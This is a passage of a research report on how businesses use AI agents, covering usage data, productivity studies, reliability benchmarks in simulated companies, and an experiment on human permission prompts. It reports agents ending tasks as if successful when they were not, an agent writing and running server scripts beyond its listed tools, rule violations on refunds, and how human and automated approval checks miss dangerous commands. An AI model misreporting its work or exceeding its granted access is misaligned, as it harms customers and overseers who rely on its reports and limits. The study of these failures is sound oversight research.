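This evidence covers only how workflows are designed, because template files do not record what happens when a workflow runs. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company might add an approval step before using one. But if a template lacks that step, the person copying it has to think of adding it.

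### Why 73% and 2.78% do not contradict each other

Suppose the shop's support worker types "please sort out this double charge" and the assistant makes all four calls without checking with her. Anthropic's method would probably count human involvement in all four, because a person is taking part in the conversation. Tang and colleagues' method would count the same arrangement as having no human approval, because the model can send the email without anyone approving it.

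The two studies also count different things. Anthropic counted calls that ran, including those that only read data or edit a file. Tang and colleagues counted workflow designs, and looked for approval only on routes to external actions. Each workflow counts once in their study, even if it runs 10,000 times a day or has never been used.

The products also differ. Much of Anthropic's sample is programming, where a person is often at the keyboard. An n8n workflow typically starts when an email arrives or at a scheduled time, and it is meant to save somebody the work, so one would expect fewer people to be involved.

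Neither percentage estimates the share of consequential actions that somebody examined before they took effect, which is probably what a manager would most like to know.

### Other providers and office assistants

OpenAI has published usage data for Codex, its own agent for programming and other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool in the week before 11 June 2026. The number of weekly Codex users had increased more than fivefold since January, growing fastest among people who were not developers. Among business customers, though, the average user in a legal role produced only 1.9% of their AI output through Codex and the rest through ChatGPT.

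The Codex data also show that some people now have several agents to supervise at once. About two thirds of business users never ran two Codex agents at the same time during that week. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. Employees in the top 1% accumulated about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools well, so Johnston and colleagues do not treat them as typical. Still, someone running five agents seems less likely to watch and step in the way Anthropic describes experienced users doing.

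Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic's agents together worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026, and six times as many by August. It also reported that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to answer, and that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, estimated use from downloads, so he could not observe whether anyone called the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads. Tools that change something include ordinary file editors, so the 65% figure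 is compatible with Anthropic's finding that very few calls are irreversible.

Data on office assistants mostly describe the tasks people give them. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* gives Anthropic's figures for 1.2 million Cowork sessions in May 2026, from more than 600,000 organisations. Business processes, such as combining status updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions, writing and other content 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. The sample behind Anthropic's 73% figure therefore looks quite unlike the work people give an office agent. Spataro (2026), a Microsoft executive, reports in *Frontier firms rebuild operating models for the age of AI* that 49% of more than 100,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot chats supported cognitive work such as analysing information. That figure describes what people asked for,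 not whether they checked what Copilot did.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), one of the outside studies of Anthropic's data, is more directly relevant to oversight, although it covers conversations and not tool calls. Researchers at Stanford analysed about 250,000 conversations and found that the person led and Claude assisted in 72%. Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%, concentrated in document generation. According to Anthropic, the researchers also found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

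## What surveys and studies of output show

Records of use show how much work people hand to assistants, but not whether the work gets better or how people spend the time they save. Researchers study these questions through surveys, experiments and counts of what people produce. They generally find that individuals get more done, but much less of the gain appears in finished products or company accounts.

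### What executives and workers report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of companies about AI, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered in May and June. Among respondents at firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots. A year earlier the share was 27%. At smaller firms it stayed at 22%.

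Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. In the previous year's report, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) put the share at 39%, but a two-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size.

The survey can't show whether large firms gained anything from buying many more agents, because the 40% describes large firms and the 37% describes firms of all sizes. The profit question also covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, and measures only whether there was any effect. A respondent whose firm's gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years. It is less likely that the survey missed a big improvement, though, because the share of respondents who reported "significant" value and at least 5% of profit from AI also stayed flat, at about 6%.

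McKinsey also found that 80% of respondents who use AI at work thought it had improved their own productivity. About 44% of those who answered that question were top executives, and only 13% had no management role. Such impressions can also be wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which developers liked code-completion tools that had little or no measurable effect. Predictions in McKinsey's survey were also inaccurate. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had.

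The software company Asana surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025. According to HR Dive, 62% considered AI agents unreliable, and 54% said agents would create extra work because teams would have to correct or redo the results. While 82% said that proper training was essential, only 38% of organisations had provided it. According to *Why Workers Still Hesitate To Embrace Their AI Colleagues* (Carey, 2025), a third of workers said that nobody is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, or that they did not know who is.

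*State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) promotes better-organised work as the remedy, and its publisher, Asana, sells software for organising work. The report claims that organisations scaling agents are 46% more likely to see real productivity gains "because" they have built the right infrastructure. A single survey cannot establish that, since well-run companies may be better at both building infrastructure and raising productivity. McKinsey reports that its most successful respondents redesign their workflows, and it has a similar interest because it advises companies on how to do so.

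Salesforce, which sells agents, found a similar worry when it surveyed 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand with the polling firm YouGov. *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* reports that 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern. These surveys are decent evidence that many employers have not told their staff who answers for an agent's mistakes, but poor evidence of how often agents make them. Asana's respondents were also describing the agents of August 2025.

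### Experiments in office work

People who take up a new tool early tend to differ from their colleagues, so a difference between users and non-users may have existed before the tool arrived. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who got the tool. The six-month study covered 7,137 workers across several industries and gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

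Workers offered the tool spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who were not. This average includes people who hardly used it. For those who used it in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. A company that buys licences for everybody should expect a saving closer to the lower figure, which comes directly from the random assignment, while the higher one depends on who counts as a user. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarises a 2026 revision that counts anyone who used the tool in the second half of the trial. On that definition, the saving for users falls to about two hours, while the average for everyone offered access hardly changes, at 1.4 hours.

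Workers also seemed to finish documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues conclude that in its first year the tool mainly affected the parts of work that people could change on their own, rather than those they had to coordinate with others.

In these applications, Copilot drafted and summarised. Similarly, in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, the assistant only suggested replies to staff, who resolved 15% more issues an hour, according to AI Native Landscape. In the refund case, such a tool could suggest wording for the email but not issue the refund.

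In the experiments reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju, 2025), the assistant could do more. People made advertisements with a human or an AI partner, and the AI could edit text, choose or generate pictures and send messages in a shared workspace. The agents changed productivity, ad performance and the variety of the output, partly by changing how the teams worked. However, the researchers decided which ads to run, so an agent's bad edit stayed in a draft unless a person published it. None of these three studies measures what happens when an assistant can send email or move money itself.

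### A company that set out to double its output

Programming produces much better records of output than most office work. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main version. A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer. It gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

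The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. AI does not account for all of this increase, because early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues before they used the tools, and other things at the company changed over the same period. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier months, and allowed for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, the gain was about 1.5 times.

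Even that is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant. The simplest model gave 42%. He and colleagues argue that the two stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use. This is plausible, but all the methods use data from developers who chose when to start.

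The researchers call the results an "upper envelope" rather than an industry average because the company was young and enthusiastic, had plenty of new code, and set no limit on spending for AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. An insurer with a 20-year-old claims system and a fixed budget should expect smaller gains.

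A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers found no sign of this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the extra lines may just be wordier code, and the data don't measure the benefit to customers.

The evidence on quality is mildly reassuring. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But they estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one. Their measures would miss faults nobody had noticed, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

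### From code to released software

A merged code change still has to be released before customers can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The researchers used internal data from Microsoft, which sells one of the AI tools, to help identify when each developer adopted AI. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

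Researchers estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended. Developers saved 180% more batches of changes (commits), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose on three of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study leaves out software that companies make for their own use, so it would not count the sales manager's dashboard however many colleagues relied on it.

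Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Plentiful code could largely make up for scarce human effort only if the elasticity were above 1.

If a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, 1% more of either raises its output by about 0.5%. For such a stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and fixed human effort, doubling the incoming code raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

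### Does review become the bottleneck?

A common explanation for such results is that AI writes faster than people can check, so review becomes the bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-made took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

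If review had simply been a bottleneck, though, unmerged work would have kept piling up. Instead, the company changed who reviewed it.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them, but the records cannot show how many.

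Waiting times also suggest that the company became faster by sending fewer changes to careful human reviewers, who did not get faster. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure later fell. For those that received a human review with comments, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

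Other evidence also points more to less review than to longer queues. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. On average, these also closed faster than other pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than from AI use itself. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

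The study by Demirer and colleagues supports the bottleneck claim less strongly than it first appears to. Their model assumes that, short of full automation, AI output is worth nothing until a person reviews it, so it cannot test whether companies get by without review. Much of the shrinkage in gains also comes before a colleague would normally see the work. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, but files touched rose only 3.9-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold. The still smaller rise in releases, 1.3-fold, could reflect a shortage of reviewers, but it could equally reflect a shortage of ideas worth releasing, or developers putting more changes into each release.

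Careful human review seems scarce, but it limits output only where an organisation insists on it. Suppose the shop in the refund case has a supervisor who can properly check 60 refunds a day, and its assistant starts proposing 120. If she keeps checking properly, customers wait. If she approves them twice as fast, or the shop hands half of them to an automated permission check, the number of completed refunds doubles, but that number doesn't show that the checking has changed.

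He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. For instance, the shop could require the supervisor to check that the complainant owns the order for every refund above £50, and then count how often she does.

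## What tests in simulated businesses show about reliability

In a simulated business, testers can check whether an assistant would handle the same request correctly twice by restoring the records and repeating the request. Counts of finished work cannot show this. Testers also know exactly what the records should contain afterwards, whereas a real company may discover an error only when somebody complains.

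### How the tests work

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe Thinkingbox, a test built at Microsoft. Its 507 tasks come from an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a digital bank's internal IT desk, and the IT and staff-support desk of a consultancy. All the companies are fictional. Each task has five parts:

- a small database of invented customers, orders, bookings or employees
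- tools that read and change the database, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP)
- a written company policy of roughly 950 to 3,700 words, covering matters such as who may have a refund and which actions need approval
- a simulated customer or colleague, which is another language model with a fixed goal and some facts that it gives only if the agent asks
- a correct final version of the database, which neither the agent nor the simulated person can see.

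In one task, a customer of the shop wants a membership upgrade but gives a name and email address only on request. When the conversation ends, software compares the whole database with the correct version. The agent fails if a value is wrong, a change is missing, or it made an extra change, such as opening a second support ticket. The agent may take its steps in any order. In 30 of the tasks, a model also checks the agent's last message, for instance to see whether it revealed confidential information about a hotel.

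Other tests check the steps an agent takes as well as the result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) presents 555 customer-service and sales tasks built at Salesforce. A task may require certain tool calls in a certain order, forbid others, and protect some records from any change. The agent must pass every check specified for the task.

The practice of repeating each task comes from tau-bench (2024), a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Its method is now more useful than its scores, because later researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. These included wrong answers in the answer key, so an agent could lose marks for doing the right thing.

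### Why an average hides unreliability

Most published scores are the share of attempts that succeed. For repeated work, a better measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent completes a task with probability p, its pass^k for that task is p^k. The score for a whole test is the mean of p^k over its tasks.

Suppose one assistant has a 90% chance of completing any given task. Its pass^8, the chance that it completes a task in all eight attempts, is 0.9^8, or 43%. A second assistant always completes half of the tasks and completes the others 80% of the time. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 58%. The second is easier to manage because a company can find out which half of the tasks needs watching, whereas the first could fail at any task.

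Real models differ in just this way. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Five of them did as follows.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
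| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The averages of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate statistically, but Opus 5 passed every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, are within a point of each other on average, but Astra passed every attempt at more than three times as many tasks and also failed every attempt at far more. An office could learn fairly quickly what Astra cannot do, while Kimi K3 might pass or fail four tasks in five on any given attempt.

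The counts in the table allow a fairer comparison than the pass^20 percentages that Li and colleagues also report. For most models, they estimated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that the model passed 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a success. The published figure for Opus 5 (47.5%) is exactly the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, with no partial credit.

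Kimi K3 has the best score on a different measure, pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. It solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once. Pass@20 is useful in programming, where people can test 20 candidate solutions and keep the one that works. It is much less useful for refunds, because the simulation restores the database before each attempt, while a second attempt in a real shop starts with whatever changes the first one made.

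An agent's average score can stay the same while the tasks it passes change. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of the 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but the results of 30 tasks changed between those rounds. Over three rounds, it averaged 85.5% and passed 434 tasks (78.2%) every time. If it had an 85.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed only about 63% of them every time, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Three passes are still weak evidence that an agent is reliable on any one task, because an agent that fails one time in ten will pass three times in a row 73% of the time.

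### Errors across the steps of one task

Errors can also accumulate within a task. The hotel tasks in Thinkingbox need about nine actions on average, and the longest needs 19. If each action is right 95% of the time and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes a nine-action task 63% of the time (0.95^9) and a 19-action task 38% of the time.

This arithmetic, which people often use to argue that agents cannot do long tasks, assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. Repairing errors matters more as tasks get longer. If the agent notices and repairs four errors in five, each step comes out right 99% of the time, and the success rates rise to 91% for nine steps and 83% for 19.

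There is good evidence that agents repair some errors. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on working copies of three business systems: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company records). One agent had to order an iPad by writing its own commands. Its first requests contained badly formed text and went to addresses that did not exist. It then saved the request to a file, tried other addresses, and placed the order. In the ServiceNow runs that the researchers examined closely, successful and failed tasks had similar rates of technical errors, so these errors alone do not explain why tasks fail.

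An agent can fix an error only if it gets some sign of it. A malformed request produces an error message, but a refund to the wrong order returns "Accepted". Bechard and colleagues found such a case in ServiceNow, where an administrator can temporarily act as another user. The agent sent its request to what looked like the right address and got back the code for success, but the switch never took effect. Agents working by typed commands failed every task of this kind, although an agent using a browser could make the switch in two clicks.

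Multiplying probabilities also assumes that errors are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This matters most when one model checks another. Suppose an agent gets 10% of refunds wrong and a second model normally misses 10% of errors. If their errors are independent, 1% of refunds will go through wrong. If the second model misses mainly the errors that the first tends to make, the figure could be close to 10%.

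### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what people mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | They run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions and the costs |
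| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | They make tools fail, change data formats and reword the request, then compare the success rate with the normal one |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | They ask for its confidence after each task and compare this with the outcome |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model looks for broken rules and rates the harm |

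The researchers average the first three into an overall score but report safety separately. An agent that causes a disaster 1% of the time and otherwise behaves well would still score well on average.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task the agent always completes scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. The first of the two imaginary assistants above, which completes each task 90% of the time, scores 0.64, and the second scores 0.68.

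An agent that always fails also scores 1, because (0 − 1)² is 1. The score is designed to measure reliability separately from ability, and predictable failure is easier to plan around. But the score can be misleading without the success rate.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that had passed the check for errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and handling files. Success rates rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA.

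Recent models give more accurate confidence estimates and break fewer rules, but the consistency of their outcomes is still low. Most models handle failing tools and changed formats well, though some do worse when a person rewords a request, for example by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This sensitivity to wording probably matters more in practice than technical faults, because a shop can test its software for faults but cannot control how customers phrase things.

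Assistants fail less often than they did two years ago, though readers could easily conclude otherwise from these results. If an assistant goes from completing each task 10% of the time to 90%, its consistency score stays at 0.64. The score's formula may also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a small model can get a high score by failing the same tasks every time. They suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

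By contrast, pass^k rises with ability, and Thinkingbox shows a large recent gain. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, while the newer Opus 5 passed 241. The two studies are compatible because models now complete many more tasks in every attempt, but on many others their results still vary from one attempt to the next.

### How much depends on the tools and the test

A test score depends on the model's tools, instructions and tasks as well as on the model itself. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, tested the same four models in three setups. Some agents used ready-made tools from public MCP servers, others operated the screens through a browser, and others typed commands in a terminal, where they could send any request the system accepts. The ranges below cover the four models.

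| Way of working | Success on all 729 tasks | Success on the 444 tasks possible with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 33–39% | 52–60% |
| Browser | 69–80% | 70–79% |
| Terminal | 73–79% | 73–79% |

For 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the public server had no suitable tool, so the first row is weak evidence that models are bad at using tools. The server could not place an order from the catalogue, for instance, so the agent with the iPad task opened a support ticket instead. Even where a tool existed, it often let the agent fill in only some of the fields.

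The researchers then gave two of the models a single general tool that could send any request to the system. The success rate rose to 73.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as with a terminal. So the problem was mostly the narrow tools, not tool calling itself. A company whose assistant keeps failing should check what its connectors can do before paying for a better model.

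Narrow tools did not always keep agents within bounds either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent needed data that no tool offered, so it created and ran a script on the server to get it. An administrator who had read the list of tools would probably not have expected this, and such a script is harder to audit than an ordinary lookup.

Scores also vary widely between and within tests. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% on Thinkingbox and 83.3% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.9% on Thinkingbox and 81.3% in the opening round of CRM-Agent-Bench. Within Thinkingbox, Opus 5 completed 81% of attempts for the shop but only 50% for the hotel company, which has the longest policy and the tasks that need the most actions. In CRM-Agent-Bench, all 16 systems did worse on customer support, where they averaged 56%, than they did overall. A good result in one department is therefore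 weak evidence of reliability in another, and none of these scores measures a model's reliability at office work in general.

The choice of model made little difference to scores at the top of CRM-Agent-Bench, where eight systems finished the first round within three points of each other, between 80.7% and 83.6%. Running the whole test cost about $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came first, and $191 with Claude Opus 5, which came second.

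### Four kinds of failure

An agent can fail by using the wrong tool, changing the wrong record, breaking a policy, or falsely reporting success. One attempt can include several of these failures, and the studies classify them differently.

**Wrong or missing tool calls.** In CRM-Agent-Bench, every system failed most often by not carrying out the actions the task required. Even the strongest system failed 54 tasks this way. In a typical example from Thinkingbox, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asks for permission to make changes. Under the policy, the agent should treat this as a new access request because the access level is different. Instead, it tries to grant the access directly and gets an error message that the employee already has access. The agent tells him that he qualifies for the higher level, but it does not recover from the error.

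**Wrong records and wrong values.** Li and colleagues classify about 80% of failures as problems with tool use and only about 10% as wrong updates. The 10% figure can miss wrong updates because the classification follows a fixed order. An attempt with an uncorrected tool error or failed lookup counts as a tool problem, even if the agent also changed the wrong record. In the comparison of databases, 78% of failed attempts across 12 of the models left a wrong value somewhere, and 43% left a change that the task did not call for. Failed attempts with such a change make up 28% of all attempts. Some of these changes are trivial, such as a duplicate ticket, and the 12 models include weak ones. The figures also do not show how often an agent changed another customer's record, which is the mistake in the refund case.

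In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks forbid at least one action, argument or change. Agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing would also respect every prohibition, so the first figure alone doesn't show reliability. In the other 8.8% of attempts, the agent broke a rule or tried to, since the test counts a violation even when the tool refused the request. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, the most common violations in their customer-service tasks involved wrong charges and refunds.

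Li and colleagues found that a less careful check would have accepted 67% of 79,853 failed attempts. In these cases, the agent had changed something, received no error in its last tool result, and ended the conversation normally with no question outstanding. Some of these agents may have ended with a partial result or an explanation rather than a false claim of success. But a supervisor who saw only the end of the conversation and a list of completed calls would have had little reason to look further.

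In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. It passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues analysed in this way, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

Partial scores are misleading for the same reason. The strongest system in CRM-Agent-Bench passed the check on its reply in 92.3% of the tasks that had such a check, and no system passed the check on its actions in more than 89.8%. The best rate for passing every check was 83.6%. A vendor could honestly advertise any of these numbers, but a correct reply about a refund is still a failure if the customer never receives the money.

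### What the simulations leave out

The simulated people in Thinkingbox are too easy to deal with. They keep to one goal and stay polite, while real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds halfway through. The simulated people are also instructed not to invent anything, but they sometimes break their instructions. Two models that checked 19,390 of their messages flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample. Mistakes by the simulated people may have caused a few of the agents' failures.

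The businesses are also tiny. Thinkingbox's shop has 86 database rows in total, and its largest company has 231. In a real customer database, a search for "Taylor Brooks" might return nine people, and a colleague might edit the right record while the agent works on it. Both would presumably make wrong updates more common.

Other features make the tests harder or narrower than ordinary work. Their tasks are not a random sample of office work, and routine requests may well be easier. Thinkingbox excludes tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which rules out much of what experienced staff do. Its agents ran at medium reasoning effort with a limit on the length of each reply, so the same models might do better at other settings. The assistants also worked without human approval, and a person at a permission prompt might stop some of these failures.

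The checks in these tests can miss important errors. In 477 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, the final message is not graded, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly, and pass. Bechard and colleagues check that the requested change exists, but not that the agent left everything else alone. They audited the requests that agents sent and found few unintended changes, but they did not measure the final state of the systems.

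A high score may also partly reflect training on similar tasks. Li and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on separate tasks in the same simulated environment. Its average on the test rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A company could benefit from this by training a model on its own procedures. For the same reason, a vendor's score on a public test may not carry over to a business with different rules.

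A company can build a small test of this kind from its own policy and its most common requests, but it would need surprisingly many attempts. An assistant that succeeds in all 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that an assistant gets fewer than one refund in a hundred wrong, the company would need about 300 attempts without an error. It would also need to repeat the test after any change to the model, the tools or the policy that might affect refunds.

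## Whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

The agents in those simulated businesses acted without human approval. Many companies instead rely on permission prompts for risky steps, which work only if people refuse the dangerous ones. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Anthropic's experiment

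Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which went as follows.

1. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour.
2. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they went.
3. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.
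4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran, because only the text had changed.
5. Anthropic compared the answers with how auto mode, its automated permission check, handled the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800) and neither stopped the remaining 110.

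| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the check approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone, and someone would still have to answer every prompt. People did worse on the commands that the check missed. They caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's.

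This is a strong argument against relying on a person to approve every step, as these testers did, but a much weaker one against human review in general. The testers did not get a short list of selected actions, and they probably had no information about the project that wasn't also available to the check. A supervisor who sees three unusual refunds a day and knows the customers differs from the testers in both respects.

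The outcome also depends on whether the check or a person makes the final decision. If the check passed all 937 commands it blocked to people as ordinary prompts, and they answered as the testers did, they would approve 800. After a block in auto mode, Claude usually looks for a safer route, but it may also ask the user for approval.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review becomes habitual, which is plausible. But testers approved about 83% even early in a session, so tiredness within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked through them faster from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

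### Objections to the experiment

The files were not the testers' own, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage, so they might read more carefully at work.

Some evidence suggests that higher stakes would not help much. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions while seeing deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, and paying people for right answers and penalizing them for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. But losing a bonus is much less serious than deleting an employer's database, so the objection still partly holds.

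A more serious gap is that every command in the comparison was dangerous. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result means little without knowing how often the check blocks safe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from the company's own staff. At that rate, a job with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. In programming, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because Claude finds another way. An office assistant wrongly blocked from emailing a quotation may have no other way to send it.

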